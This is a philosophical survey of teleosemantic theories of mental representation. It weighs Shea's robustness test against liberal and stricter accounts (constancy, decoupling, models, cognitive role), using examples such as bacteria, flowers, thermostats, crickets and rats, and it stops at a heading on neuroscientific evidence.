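Even accurate signals would not settle what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and a thirsty animal can drink or eat food that contains water. These options differ in energy use and danger. Going hungry for a while is far less serious than meeting a predator on the way to food. Spurrett accepts that a fixed ranking of drives often works well enough, but argues that selection will favour something more flexible if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

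Spurrett seems right that a shared interest removes deception without making signals clear. His example of temperature receptors suggests that an animal may need a state that combines several cues to describe its own condition, while the choice between shivering and huddling suggests that it may also need a directive state that can lead to different behaviours. These are separate conclusions, because an animal could have one state without the other. For example, a single reliable signal of cold could still lead to several ways of getting warm.

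Papineau doubts that drives and preferences are sharply divided. Hormones may switch the male sex drive on and off, but its aim is to fertilise eggs, which lie outside the male's body. So even a basic drive can aim at something distal. Papineau proposes that a motivational state is one whose function is to produce a definite effect, while a belief-like state has no effect of its own and serves whichever motivation is active. For example, a rat might learn to respond to a bell by pressing a lever when it is hungry and pulling a chain when it is thirsty. The rat's representation of the bell is belief-like because the action it leads to depends on what the rat wants.

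Spurrett has a more modest view of preferences than Sterelny does. He takes them to be states that represent the expected value of outcomes or actions, which doesn't require representing a goal, and he thinks many animals, including some insects, probably have them. He also adopts Shea's account of representation. Shea discusses a simple system that calculates how likely each available action is to be rewarded, and says that only its outputs have directive content. By the same reasoning, Spurrett's preferences seem to describe how rewarding an action would be. A thirsty animal could then weigh the value of a drink against the risk of a predator at the waterhole using only descriptive states, and would need a directive state only once it had chosen what to do.

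## Does the combined test still credit too many systems?

On Shea's account, a plant with two ways of detecting the evening may well represent the time of day. Critics have long complained that teleosemantic theories find representations in too many places, and a theory that lets in flowers seems open to the same complaint. We can state it as an argument:

1. Selection, learning and design all favour outcomes that a system produces robustly.
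2. An outcome that is robust, and also stabilised or designed, is a task function, and task functions ground representation.
3. So nearly every system that has evolved, learned or come from a designer contains representations.

Shea can't simply reject the first premise, because he relies on something close to it. He treats robustness, stabilisation and internal tracking as a natural cluster because selection and learning tend to make useful outcomes more robust. The stronger this tendency, the more systems will fall within the cluster.

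Shea replies that the argument uses "robust" in two senses. Cells keep their metabolism going through many disturbances, and under severe stress they can try out new metabolic networks. A developing cell starts many microtubules, the fine tubes that give it structure, and preserves only those that reach their targets. These processes are robust in an ordinary biological sense, but they involve changes in the cell itself. A robust outcome function requires a response to different external inputs and success in different external conditions. The first premise is plausible for robustness in general, while the second requires robustness in dealing with the outside world. Shea would also call the second premise incomplete, because a task function grounds content only if internal states that track the world help to carry it out.

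### Which systems pass?

The table lists the systems that Shea discusses under this heading.

| System | Cues | Distal condition | Does it represent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetotactic bacterium | Magnetic field | Oxygen-free water | No, it has only one cue |
| Bacterial signalling that detects one cue | That cue | Varies | No, however complex the mechanism |
| Root growing towards water | Water at the root | None | No, nothing distal is involved |
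| Seedling growing upwards | Gravity | Sunlight above the soil | No, it has only one cue |
| Metabolism and cell development | Changes in or at the cell | None | No, the robustness is internal |
| Flower that closes in the evening | Temperature and light | Evening | Probably, in a very simple way |
| Hormonal signalling | Often several | For example, other members of the species | In some cases |
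| Immune system | Various signs of a threat | The threat | Quite possibly |
| Single cell in a body | Perhaps several signals | Stress in the body as a whole | Possibly |
| Thermostat with two sensors | Sunlight and thermal expansion | Room temperature | Yes, but its content explains little |
| Sophisticated guided missile | Depends on its guidance system | Location of the target | Yes, and its content may explain a lot |

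Magnetotactic bacteria have been a standard example since Dretske discussed them in 1986. These marine bacteria can survive only without oxygen, and contain magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. They follow the field north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern hemisphere, which takes them away from the surface to oxygen-free water. A southern bacterium moved to the northern hemisphere would be led by its magnet towards the oxygen-rich surface and die. Philosophers have suggested that the magnet represents north, or oxygen-free water, but *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* doubts that it represents anything.

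Shea agrees that the magnetotactic bacterium has no representations. Reaching oxygen-free water is a stabilised function of its movement, but the bacterium depends on a single input to get there, so the outcome isn't robust. It also seems to have too little going on inside it to carry out an algorithm, since even a dead bacterium turns to line up with a magnetic field.

The root and the seedling fail the combined test for different reasons. Selection favoured roots that responded to the water they touched, so the explanation for that response involves no distal condition. Even if a root also benefits from water further along, and the moisture at its tip is a sign of that water, the root still has only one cue. The seedling does need something distal, the sunlight above the soil, but its only cue is gravity.

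Several of these verdicts depend on simplified descriptions. Shea says that he is judging the bacterium as philosophers usually describe it, and that giving the flower a second cue makes it "more biologically realistic". A seedling that used light as well as gravity would need a new verdict. Second cues may be common, since the cockroach seemed to use only one cue until biologists tested it with spiders. If they are, many organisms will leave the upper half of the table once biologists study them closely, and the objection will regain much of its force. Shea's best defence is that two cues aren't enough unless some internal state bridges them, and the cockroach may have no such state.

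### When does a part have tasks of its own?

Many parts of an animal respond to events elsewhere in its body. These events are internal to the animal but can be distal for one of its cells, so a cell with several ways of detecting that the animal is under stress could have a task function of its own. But if every useful response by a part counted, the test would again credit too many systems with representations.

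Shea therefore requires the stabilising process to act on the part itself. Selection for whole animals whose parts responded in a certain way isn't enough. Learning-like processes within a cell meet the requirement, and the immune system may too, because it generates many variants and keeps the ones that work.

The heart, which is not Shea's example, shows how the rule works. It has no task functions of its own, because hearts exist because of what they did for whole animals, and nothing selects or trains a heart separately. Considered alone, though, it looks a lot like the flower. It beats faster when certain nerves stimulate it and also when adrenaline reaches it in the blood, and both cues tend to occur during exertion, a condition beyond the heart's own surface. The animal as a whole was selected for speeding up its heart, but supplying its own muscles with blood seems to be internal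 robustness, like metabolism.

Hormonal signalling and the brain may also lack task functions of their own. Hormones and brain states can still represent, because they help the whole animal deal with its surroundings, for instance by tracking other members of its species in several ways. The rule only excludes a further set of contents that depends on tasks of the hormonal system or the brain.

The rule is harder to apply to processes that work on parts for the benefit of the whole. The immune system selects among its own variants, and learning retains some changes in the brain rather than others, but both processes evolved because they helped animals. Shea says that selection may give the immune system task functions, but that learning counts against the brain's having any. He may be right, but we would need a clearer account of what it means for a process to act on a part as such.

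### The bacterium that tumbles

*E. coli* is harder to classify than the magnetotactic bacteria. Shea uses its escape from harmful chemicals to illustrate stabilised functions, and describes the escape as robust, but doesn't mention it when he discusses which systems represent. We therefore have to infer from his other cases whether its internal states would count as representations.

Suppose the bacterium responds to just one harmful chemical. Shea's treatment of bacterial signalling then suggests that it represents nothing, because it has only one cue. His treatment of roots supports the same conclusion, because the chemical the bacterium detects at its surface is also what harms it. The bacterium can reach safety from many positions, by different sequences of swimming and tumbling, but variety in its movements can't make up for the missing second input.

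*E. coli* has several types of receptor, which respond to different substances but affect the same tumbling mechanism. A state that several of these receptors can produce looks more like the state in the flower. The substances all make a place better or worse for the bacterium, so the state might represent that conditions are getting worse. This would be a very simple case of bridging, and it is doubtful whether "conditions are getting worse" is distal.

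*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is much less cautious. It says that bacteria have an internal model that supports "decisions" between swimming straight and tumbling, and makes tumbling more likely when conditions worsen. It connects this with the "good regulator" theorem, which it takes to show that a system can control its surroundings adaptively only if it contains or embodies a model of them. If embodying a model in this sense were enough for representation, an ordinary thermostat would presumably qualify, but Shea's test is much stricter.

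### What does the thermostat's content explain?

Shea's thermostat has one sensor for sunlight and another that expands when heated. It controls the room's temperature by adjusting a radiator valve and an air vent. If a thermostat with only the expanding sensor were set to 20°C, it might heat the room to 20°C, and the sun might then warm it to 22°C. Shea's thermostat can turn the radiator down as soon as the sun comes out.

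Keeping the temperature steady is arguably a robust outcome, and the designer's intentions can make it a task function. The thermostat therefore has states with content. But Shea accepts that this content adds little or nothing to an explanation of how each sensor affects the valve and the vent.

This looks like a concession to the objection, which is partly about attributions that explain nothing. Shea also denies that the rifle's firing pin represents anything. If content adds almost nothing to explaining the thermostat either, treating the two differently may seem arbitrary.

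Shea replies that a system can have content even if that content is useful to no one. On this view, the definition picks out a combination of properties because the combination usually supports good explanations, but a system can have the combination without that benefit. Similarly, a map of a single straight road is still a map, even though nobody needs it. The rifle lacks the combination because it has no robust outcome function.

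The reply is consistent, and Shea can also say what makes content more or less explanatory. Content explains more when a system's inputs and movements are more varied, and when its function comes from selection, learning and survival acting together rather than from just one source. The thermostat does poorly in all these respects, whereas a sophisticated missile can respond to so many situations that explaining its behaviour without content may be impossible in practice.

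A graded notion of explanatory value answers part of the objection by explaining why we should care about the contents of some systems and not others. But it also means we learn very little from knowing that a system represents until we know how robust its behaviour is and how much its internal states bridge. Shea gives no way of measuring this, so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether a given attribution was worth making.

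The thermostat also weakens Shea's reply to the philosopher Tyler Burge, who complains that teleosemantic theories attribute content where it has no real explanatory value. Shea answers that content has explanatory value throughout the wide class of systems his theory covers. By his own account, the thermostat belongs to that class, yet content explains almost nothing there. He is more convincing when he denies that a good theory must restrict representation to minds. He started from explanations in psychology and neuroscience, asked what makes them work, and found that the same conditions hold elsewhere. A stricter theory might not exclude plants either. Morgan (2018), in *Mindless accuracy*, argues that even Burge's theory implies that plants have states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

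Some philosophers would withhold content from all the systems in the table. According to Mann and Pain's *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2021), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that organisms have states whose function is to track things in the world, and that these states can fail to do so, but deny that this gives the states content that could be true or false. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) gives a similar account of fungi, on which a fungus remembers because it uses its past interactions to keep itself within the limits it needs to survive, and needs no internal representations to do so.

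Mann and Pain reply to Hutto and Myin with the example of car headlights that turn on when a sensor detects a drop in the surrounding light. In a more sophisticated version, the headlights' brightness depends on how dark it is. The designer intended each sensor signal to match a certain light level, so a signal can fail to match even though signals and light levels usually correlate. Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory bases truth and falsity on this intended match rather than on correlation. This seems to answer the charge that such signals can't be false, but it doesn't show that calling them false explains anything, which is what the over-attribution objection is about.

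### Is wide attribution harmless?

At the opposite extreme, Artiga (2016) defends liberal representationalism, the view that many detectors are representations, in *Liberal Representationalism*. A detector is a mechanism that responds to one kind of stimulus and produces one kind of effect. For example, rival male sticklebacks have red bellies in the mating season, and seeing a red belly triggers a brain state that makes a male attack. Teleosemantic theories like Millikan's imply that this state represents something, and Artiga thinks we should accept that implication.

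He begins with what he calls the exclusion argument. According to this argument, a state is a representation only if calling it one has some explanatory value. Causes, correlations and biological functions completely explain what the stickleback's state does, so content has no explanatory value here and the state is not a representation.

Artiga replies that the two explanations compete only if they are independent. If being a representation just is having certain functions, as teleosemantics holds, then an explanation that cites those functions already cites content. He adds that a state can be a representation even if another kind of explanation is more useful for some simple mechanisms. Shea says much the same about the thermostat.

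Another argument contrasts plovers, a kind of shorebird, with ants that remove dead nestmates in response to certain chemicals. When researchers put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. The piping plover draws predators away from its nest with a distracting display, which it adjusts to the intruder's distance, line of approach and level of threat. Sterelny argues that the plover would respond to an approaching predator even if the sights and sounds were different, whereas the ant responds only to the chemicals. So the best explanation of the plover's behaviour mentions danger, while chemicals best explain what the ant does.

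Artiga answers that ants would also have removed their dead if they had evolved to use a different cue, and that some related species do use different cues. "They detect dead nestmates" covers all these cases, while a list of chemicals does not. He accepts that this involves imagining a different evolutionary history, but thinks that if we disallow this, we must also rule out innate representations in humans. One hypothesised example is an inborn mechanism in infants that responds to a few visual features of spiders.

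The generalisation across species holds, but it mainly explains why evolution keeps producing ants that remove corpses. We can predict what a particular ant will do from the chemicals alone. A plover's state links different cues within one animal, so mentioning the predator helps explain how that animal behaves now. The infant case is less of a problem than Artiga suggests, because a mechanism that combines several features of spiders may not be a one-cue mechanism.

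Artiga also considers the objection that liberalism has absurd consequences. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, defends a stricter teleosemantic theory of perception and gives the example of vasopressin. The brain releases this hormone when the blood becomes too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. A liberal theory seems to imply that vasopressin represents high concentration. Artiga says that a liberal could add conditions to exclude some such cases, but he accepts that hormones represent, since biologists already describe them as signals. On Shea's theory, vasopressin probably has no content of this sort, because keeping the blood at the right concentration is an internal matter.

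### Crickets, moths and Schulte's challenge

In a later paper, *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga goes further and argues that detectors are representations in the fullest sense. His main example is a cricket that escapes from bats. A bat's ultrasound sets off receptors in the cricket's ears, and these activate a nerve cell called AN2, which makes the cricket steer away. Artiga holds that the activity of AN2 represents a bat, even though ultrasound is the only cue.

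The most important of Artiga's three objections to Shea's robustness requirement is that content explains the cricket's success without robustness. Crickets escape because AN2 carries information about bats and because selection connected it to the right movement. More cues would make the cricket more reliable but wouldn't change this explanation. Ganson takes a similar view in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, which opposes liberalism, Ganson argues that we need the information in sensory states to explain how behaviour is coordinated with the conditions in which it succeeds, such as ovulation with the presence of a male.

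Artiga's second point is that many detectors are robust in a weak sense. Nerve cells in a guinea pig's auditory system adjust their sensitivity when a sound continues, and AN2 may do the same. But this wouldn't satisfy Shea, because a cell that adjusts its sensitivity to sound still has only one kind of input.

Finally, Artiga notes that Shea offers sufficient conditions for representation, not necessary ones, so detectors could be representations of another kind. This is a fair reading of Shea's pluralism, and it limits what Shea can conclude from the table, because a bacterium that fails his conditions could still represent something in another sense.

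Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, replies to the first of Artiga's two papers. Artiga had listed him among the philosophers who use the exclusion argument. Schulte distinguishes that argument from what he considers the real explanatory challenge, and holds that Artiga does not adequately answer the challenge. Artiga's later paper credits Schulte with the question of what content adds to a purely causal account of how a stimulus leads to behaviour.

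Artiga's reply to the exclusion argument does not settle this question. If being a representation just is having a certain function, then content explains whatever that function explains. But the function might explain nothing about the behaviour in question. Bats emit ultrasound, ultrasound activates AN2, and AN2 makes the cricket turn. These facts already explain how crickets escape bats. The function of AN2 instead explains why crickets have such a cell.

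Artiga's better answer is that representations help explain behaviour that fails. Pheromone traps lure male moths by giving off the scent of a female, but no female is present to cause the moth's approach. Artiga argues that we can explain the approach by saying that the moth's internal state represents a female willing to mate. If we say instead that the scent correlates with females, we have to explain why females matter more than everything else it correlates with, including traps. And if we answer that the moth's response has the function of leading it to females, we have cited the facts that teleosemantics identifies with content.

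So a bare causal account leaves something out, but not much. The scent explains why the moth flew into the trap. To explain why that was a mistake, we also need the function, which we can state in one sentence about how past moths found mates. The same is true of the magnetotactic bacterium moved to the wrong hemisphere. Explaining the mistakes of the monkey that compares two collections of objects takes longer, because many different sights and sounds can lead it to the same choice, and we have to identify what those sights and sounds have in common.

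Artiga also argues that attributing content helps research. Investigators asked which part of AN2's activity carries the message and found that bursts of firing predict the cricket's turn, while isolated spikes do not. But they could have used the same experiments to find out which part of the activity makes the cricket turn, without mentioning content.

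## Should the bar be set higher?

Talk of content explains little about a cricket that flees ultrasound or a thermostat with two sensors. One response is to reserve the word "representation" for systems where such talk explains more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out that Sterelny and Ramsey complained about over-attribution before Burge did, but the three propose quite different remedies. Other philosophers have added tests. Some concern how a system forms a state, others what the system can do with it, and one what kind of system it is.

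### Perceptual constancy

As someone walks round a square table, its image on their retina keeps changing shape and from most positions isn't square, but they see one table with one shape. Psychologists call this shape constancy. People also perceive size, colour and loudness as fairly constant while the stimulation reaching their senses varies. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher describe a constancy mechanism as a capacity to respond to varying stimulation with a single type of response that tracks a single type of distal condition.

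This is difficult because different things can produce the same stimulation. A beetle 1 centimetre long seen from 10 centimetres away casts an image as long as that of a bird 10 centimetres long seen from a metre away. For fairly small objects,

size ≈ distance × visual angle,

where the visual angle, in radians, is how much of the field of view the object takes up. Both animals take up 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, so a frog would need to register distance as well to tell them apart by size. Frogs seem to do this. Early researchers thought that retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots triggered feeding almost by themselves. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore such a spot if a large, distant object causes it, and respond to a bigger spot if a small object nearby causes it.

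In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that a sensory state represents something if and only if it is produced by a constancy mechanism. Without constancy, a state merely registers stimulation at the sensory surface, so it cannot be accurate or inaccurate. A constancy mechanism separates that stimulation from what it indicates about the world by relying on what usually causes it, so the mechanism can produce an inaccurate state in unusual conditions.

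Burge doesn't think biological function can explain this kind of inaccuracy. In Burge and Muñoz-Suárez's interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), he says that functions concern practical capacities, whereas a perceptual state's job is "to get something right, not to get something done". Shea discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that supports Burge. Suppose that whenever a predator is 30 feet away, a creature represents it as 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. Selection would then favour this representation even though it is always wrong.

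Shea replies that the example works only if the state has a second use. If the creature uses the state only to flee, and fleeing at that speed was the best response to a predator at 30 feet, then the state represents a predator at 30 feet and is correct. If the creature also used the state to aim stones, the state might represent a predator at 20 feet. Shea sees no reason to think the simple systems his theory covers have two uses that conflict like this. He adds that selection can make an animal so cautious that it often represents a predator when there is none. His theory therefore allows an animal to be wrong while working as selection shaped it to. But what counts as being wrong still depends on what was useful in the past, which Burge denies.

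Burge's test excludes the flower, the thermostat and hormones. He also holds that representation is distinctively psychological. In his view, perceptual psychology already explains how people see accurately and when they suffer illusions, so its central notion, representation, needs no definition in biological terms. In *Perception*, Burge (2022) treats perception as the most primitive type of representational mind.

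Shea's answer is pluralist. He allows that Burge may be right about conscious perception, belief and desire, whose content may differ in kind from the content Shea's own theory describes and may involve norms from language and social life. But he sees no reason to think that the kind of content that unconscious states have occurs only in minds, because other computational systems can have the same functional organisation.

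Shea also points out that Burge's account is circular, which Burge accepts. Representations are states that can be accurate or inaccurate, and a state that many different inputs produce shows constancy only if it can be accurate or inaccurate. Shea thinks Burge has a good answer to someone who doubts that representations exist, because psychology uses them successfully. The circularity is more of a problem for someone who wants a test for representation. To find out whether the flower shows constancy, we would first have to know whether its state can be accurate or inaccurate, which is what we wanted the test to tell us.

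Adams and Maher doubt that constancy is enough for representation. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature, and an animal can shiver when its temperature hasn't dropped. Burge would not call shivering a representation. But a constancy mechanism seems to differ only in that its function is to indicate something further away, and Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter. They also ask whether, if variation in the stimulation is what matters, we represent cubes but not spheres, since a sphere casts a round image from every side. This example isn't very troubling, because the same mechanism handles both shapes and can cope with variation even if a particular object produces none.

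They also object that constancy mechanisms cannot correct themselves. These mechanisms often get size wrong in predictable ways, because the size of the retinal image still influences them somewhat. Adams and Maher hold that such errors count as inaccuracies only if the system can change its behaviour in response to them. A window that ought to be shut can't shut itself, so it fails only by our standard. They suggest that a larger system might provide the correction. For example, adult vervet monkeys may punish infants for false alarm calls.

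This condition seems too demanding. The error inside Shea's off-course missile explains why it misses, even if the missile could never discover it.

### Constancy as a biological function

Schulte's teleosemantic theory of perception keeps Burge's condition but avoids the circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte requires sensory representations to come from systems with constancy mechanisms, and describes those mechanisms without assuming that they represent anything. The theory allows other kinds of representation only in systems that have sensory ones. So it excludes the flower and the thermostat without making representation psychological by definition.

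Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, explains how constancy is also meant to settle what a state represents. Worms activate certain cells in a toad's midbrain by producing worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so the cells might represent the patterns instead of the worms. Because of constancy, very different retinal patterns can activate the cells, so no single pattern is a better candidate for the content than the worm. Schulte also rules out a long disjunction of patterns by requiring the content to be the least disjunctive of the state's normal causes.

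Garson objects that this reasoning doesn't favour constancy in particular. Dretske already applied it in 1986 to any animal with two ways of detecting the same thing, such as one that can detect a snake by sight or by sound. Constancy mechanisms, as far as Garson can tell, work within a single sense, so they are only a special case. Dretske's version would also cover a flower that responds to light and temperature. If the aim is to explain how a state can be about something distal, the flower seems to qualify, and we need some other reason to exclude it. Garson considers the reply that Schulte means to explain only perception, but prefers the more general theory. Schulte (2022) defends the proposal against this criticism in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*.

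Dretske himself rules out disjunctive contents by appealing to animals that can learn new cues, such as a kangaroo rat that comes to detect rattlesnakes by smell as well as by sight and sound. Because the rat can learn new cues, no fixed list of stimuli gives the content of its state. Requiring such learning would be another way to raise the bar and exclude the flower.

One difference between constancy and the flower might justify Schulte's restriction. In the flower, dim light indicates evening whatever the temperature. In size constancy, what one input indicates depends on another, so the same small spot can indicate food when the object is near and something much too big to eat when it is far away. But an engineer could easily build this feature into a thermostat. A second sensor could measure any sunlight falling on the sensor that expands, and the thermostat could subtract the sunlight's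 effect to track the room's temperature in both sun and shade. If this counts as a constancy mechanism, then constancy alone won't exclude devices whose content explains almost nothing.

### Decoupled representation

Sterelny's test concerns what a system can do with a state. A state is decoupled if it isn't tied to any one behaviour. The belief that a shop is shut might lead someone to try another shop, borrow some milk or go without, depending on what they want. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book, contrasts this with ants that remove their dead. Such an ant doesn't have separate states for describing the corpse and directing its removal. Without that separation, it can't work out how to get what it wants. Sterelny calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because they help an animal in many actions.

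Sterelny uses decoupling to identify belief-like states, and can allow that simpler states represent in some weaker sense. If decoupling were required for all representation, it would exclude far more than the flower. The state that triggers a frog's tongue would fail the test if it only ever led to snapping, and so would a bee's inner map if the bee used it only to find nectar.

Sterelny links decoupling closely to response breadth, the range of behaviours with which an animal can respond to something. He writes that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". The blog post argues that an animal can have either one without the other. An animal might have many responses, each with its own specific stimulus, and no decoupled states. Another might choose between just two options using a long-term memory that isn't tied to any behaviour. This seems right, because we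 can't tell from the number of an animal's responses whether any of them depend on the same state. Decoupling requires that one state can lead to different behaviours depending on the animal's other states, as with Papineau's rat, whose response to a bell depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

By that standard, decoupling may be as widespread among animals as Christensen claims. Walmsley describes Christensen as arguing that this most complex kind of control evolved as early as the nervous system. Christensen also argues that Sterelny's definition fails to capture belief-like states. If decoupling is that widespread, the test excludes plants and thermostats but very few animals. That would be a problem for Sterelny, who wanted decoupling to help explain how human-like beliefs evolved from something simpler, but it would not make the test a bad boundary for representation.

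### Active consumers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proposal by Butlin that focuses on the consumer, the system that responds to a state. Butlin requires the consumer to be active, meaning that one process generates its behaviour and a separate process coordinates that behaviour with conditions in the environment. For example, hunger might make a rat set out to find food, while its place cells affect which way it goes. In the flower, by contrast, the same state both registers the evening and makes the petals close.

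On this view, a state can represent even if a very simple sensor produces it. A car's fuel gauge needs only a float and a needle, but the driver can use it to decide whether to stop for petrol, take a shorter route or turn back. Suppose a single kind of sensor in an animal's body signals how much water the animal has left. The signal involves no constancy, so Burge and Schulte would exclude it. But if the animal is already travelling for some other reason, and uses the signal to decide how far to go from the river, then the signal seems to do much the same job as the gauge.

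The condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. *E. coli* swims and tumbles even when nothing around it changes, and the signals from its receptors only alter how often it tumbles. One process seems to generate the movement and another seems to adjust it to the surroundings. A thermostat might also meet the condition if a timer turned the heating on every morning and the sensors adjusted it. To exclude these cases, Butlin would need to say more about what makes two processes distinct, or about what counts as generating behaviour.

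### Models and maps

Ramsey counts a state as a representation when it serves as part of an internal model. As Morgan explains, such a model has the same abstract structure as something outside the system, and the system uses the model to reason about or deal with that thing. This gives Ramsey a clear answer to his job description challenge, because we already understand how people use maps. A mountaineer finds a route by relying on the match between the lines on the map and the shape of the land, and a brain could do something similar without anyone inside to read the map.

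Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, develop this idea into four conditions:

- the structure of the model corresponds to the structure of something relevant to the system's task;
- the system relies on this correspondence to guide what it does;
- the system can also use the model offline, as a rat does when it plans a route before setting out; and
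- the system can detect when the model fails to match the world, and update it.

When a rat navigates, its map seems to meet all four conditions, but the individual place cells do not. Considered alone, a cell that fires whenever the rat is in a certain corner looks like a receptor for that corner. Shea makes a related point about planning while the rat is resting, when activity in a single place cell achieves nothing and two cells must be active together before anything can be correct or incorrect.

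Ramsey's test excludes the flower and the many brain states that he regards as receptors. Morgan argues that the test fails to separate receptors from models, because once both are carefully defined, anything that qualifies as one also qualifies as the other. The metal strip in a thermostat suggests how. The strip bends further as the air gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat relies on that match. If a model needs nothing more, then the strip, which is one of Ramsey's own examples of a receptor, is also a very simple model.

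Morgan also argues that plants contain structural representations. His example is the circadian clock, a cycle of chemical reactions inside the plant's cells that takes about 24 hours. The stages of the cycle correspond to the stages of the day, and the plant can use this correspondence to prepare for dawn before any light arrives. Lee and Calder's extra conditions may not exclude the clock either, because it continues for days in constant light or darkness, and changes in light correct it when it drifts from the actual time.

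Morgan accepts that these clocks may be genuine representations. He concludes that structural representation is not distinctively mental. He thinks it seems mental only because philosophers confuse it with the models people use in memory and imagination. Something similar might separate the rat from the plant. A resting rat can run through a route it isn't taking, whereas the plant's clock only tracks the current time. This difference looks important, but we need a further condition to capture it, because the rat's map and the plant's clock both correspond in structure to something outside.

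### A place in a cognitive system

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, proposes such a condition while defending the simple detectors that Ramsey dismisses. On his view, a detector in a brain can be a mental representation even if a similar detector in a plant is not. A state is a mental representation if:

(a) it belongs to a properly mental system, and helps to explain how the interacting parts of that system produce intelligent behaviour;

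(b) it helps to guide this behaviour partly because of what it detects or carries information about; and

(c) it has this role because of distinctively cognitive kinds of processing, such as learning that adjusts the system's connections to reduce its errors.

Rupert builds on Dretske's answer to a puzzle about how content could cause anything. The sound of an opera singer's words can break a glass, but their meaning has nothing to do with the breaking. A brain state likewise seems to cause movement through its physical properties alone. Dretske appeals to the learning that gave the state its role. If cows, and occasionally horses, activate a state in a farmer's brain, fetching a milking stool is useful only when there is a cow, so learning connects the state with fetching the stool because the state detects cows. Each time, the state's physical properties make the farmer move, but they do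 so because of this past connection with cows.

This is a good reason to care about where a detector is. In a system that can learn, a cow detector could acquire many other roles, and each would depend on what it detects. The flower and the thermostat have no such processes, so they contain no mental representations. Rupert takes no position on whether they contain representations of some other kind. His view allows that representations are everywhere, and also that there is no general category of representation.

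One worry is that the test relies on our already knowing which systems are mental. Rupert's examples of cognitive processing include learning from errors and merging several rules that a system has often used together into one more flexible rule. We can't tell from these examples whether a honeybee qualifies, or why the immune system, which keeps the variants that work, should not. Rupert's general approach suggests that we should leave this question to cognitive science. He thinks theorists may define such notions as they like, provided the resulting models explain what people and animals do. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the test to decide a case that cognitive science has not yet settled.

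### Do the stricter tests agree?

The table applies each test to the flower, the thermostat and the rat's place cells. It also includes the frog's feeding state, because the frog has size constancy. Most of the verdicts are inferred from the tests, since few of these philosophers discuss all four cases.

| Test | Two-cue flower | Two-sensor thermostat | Rat's place cells | Frog's feeding state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
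| Stabilisation and robustness | Yes, in a very simple way | Yes, but its content explains little | Yes | Yes |
| Constancy, within psychology | No | No | Probably, but not as perception | Probably |
| Constancy, as a biological function | No | No | Yes, given the rat's perception | Yes |
| Decoupling | No | No | Yes | No, if it only leads to snapping |
| Active consumer | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
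| Part of a model | No | No, unless a metal strip is a model | Yes, as parts of a map | No |
| Place in a cognitive system | Not a mental one | Not a mental one | Yes | Unclear |

The place cells pass all six of the stricter tests, and the flower and the thermostat fail them, at least on the intended reading. The tests agree for unrelated reasons, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. A flower that closed by an internal clock instead of by light and temperature could pass the model test, but it would lack the two cues that made the original flower pass Shea's. A thermostat that subtracted the effect of sunlight might show constancy, and one with a timer might count as an active consumer, but neither would be any more like a mind.

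The tests already give different results for the frog. When it tells a small, near object from a large, distant one, it has the kind of perceptual ability that Burge and Schulte consider essential. Sterelny's test excludes the state behind this ability if the frog can use it for only one thing, and Ramsey regards the frog's fly-detecting cells as receptors rather than representations.

### One kind or several?

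These examples give only weak evidence that representation is a single kind with a disputed boundary. If it were, we would expect the features in these tests to occur together in clear cases and separately only in marginal ones. The rat fits, since it has constancy, decoupled states and a map. But the frog has constancy without an obvious map, and a plant's clock has a map-like structure without constancy. Neither seems to be a defective version of what the rat has.

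More plausibly, there are several kinds of representation, and most of these philosophers leave room for that. Lee and Calder, like Shea, offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. Sterelny is interested in belief-like states, and Rupert in mental ones. Even Ramsey's method of examining what particular theories need, as Morgan describes it, allows for several job descriptions for representations. The flower could then represent the evening in Shea's sense while having nothing like a belief or a map.

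Pluralism doesn't remove every disagreement. Ramsey thinks the edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex do nothing that deserves to be called representing, whereas for Shea such cells can represent if they help to explain how the animal succeeds. Burge and Shea would still disagree about very simple systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge assumes that a theory should attribute representations only where they can figure in distinctively psychological explanations. Shea doesn't require the explanation to be psychological. To that extent, their disagreement reflects a choice about which explanations matter.

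Once someone has made that choice, though, whether a given feature helps is a factual question. Knowing that a frog has size constancy lets us predict that it will ignore a large, distant object whose image is the same size as a fly's. If a state is decoupled, we can expect it to lead to different behaviour when the animal wants something else. If a rat has a map, we can make predictions about routes it has never taken. Because these features support different predictions, anyone who calls a state a representation should say which of them it has. Otherwise readers may take evidence for a weak kind of representation to support predictions that require a stronger one. Learning that the flower represents the evening, for example, gives us no reason to expect it to be able to use that information for anything except closing.

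## What evidence shows that a brain state represents something?

To find out whether a rat has a map or a frog has size constancy, neuroscientists have to measure what happens in its brain. They might record from a few hundred cells while an animal looks at pictures, or use a scanner to estimate how active a region is. They must then decide whether the results show that the brain represents anything. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence researchers usually cite into four kinds, which they call dimensions.

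Researchers can test the claim that the fusiform face area represents faces by checking its activity for four properties. The activity is sensitive to faces if it carries information about them, and specific to faces if it changes mostly when a face appears or disappears. It is invariant to lighting if faces have the same effect on it in any light. It is functional if later processes in the brain use the information about faces.

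### Putting numbers on information

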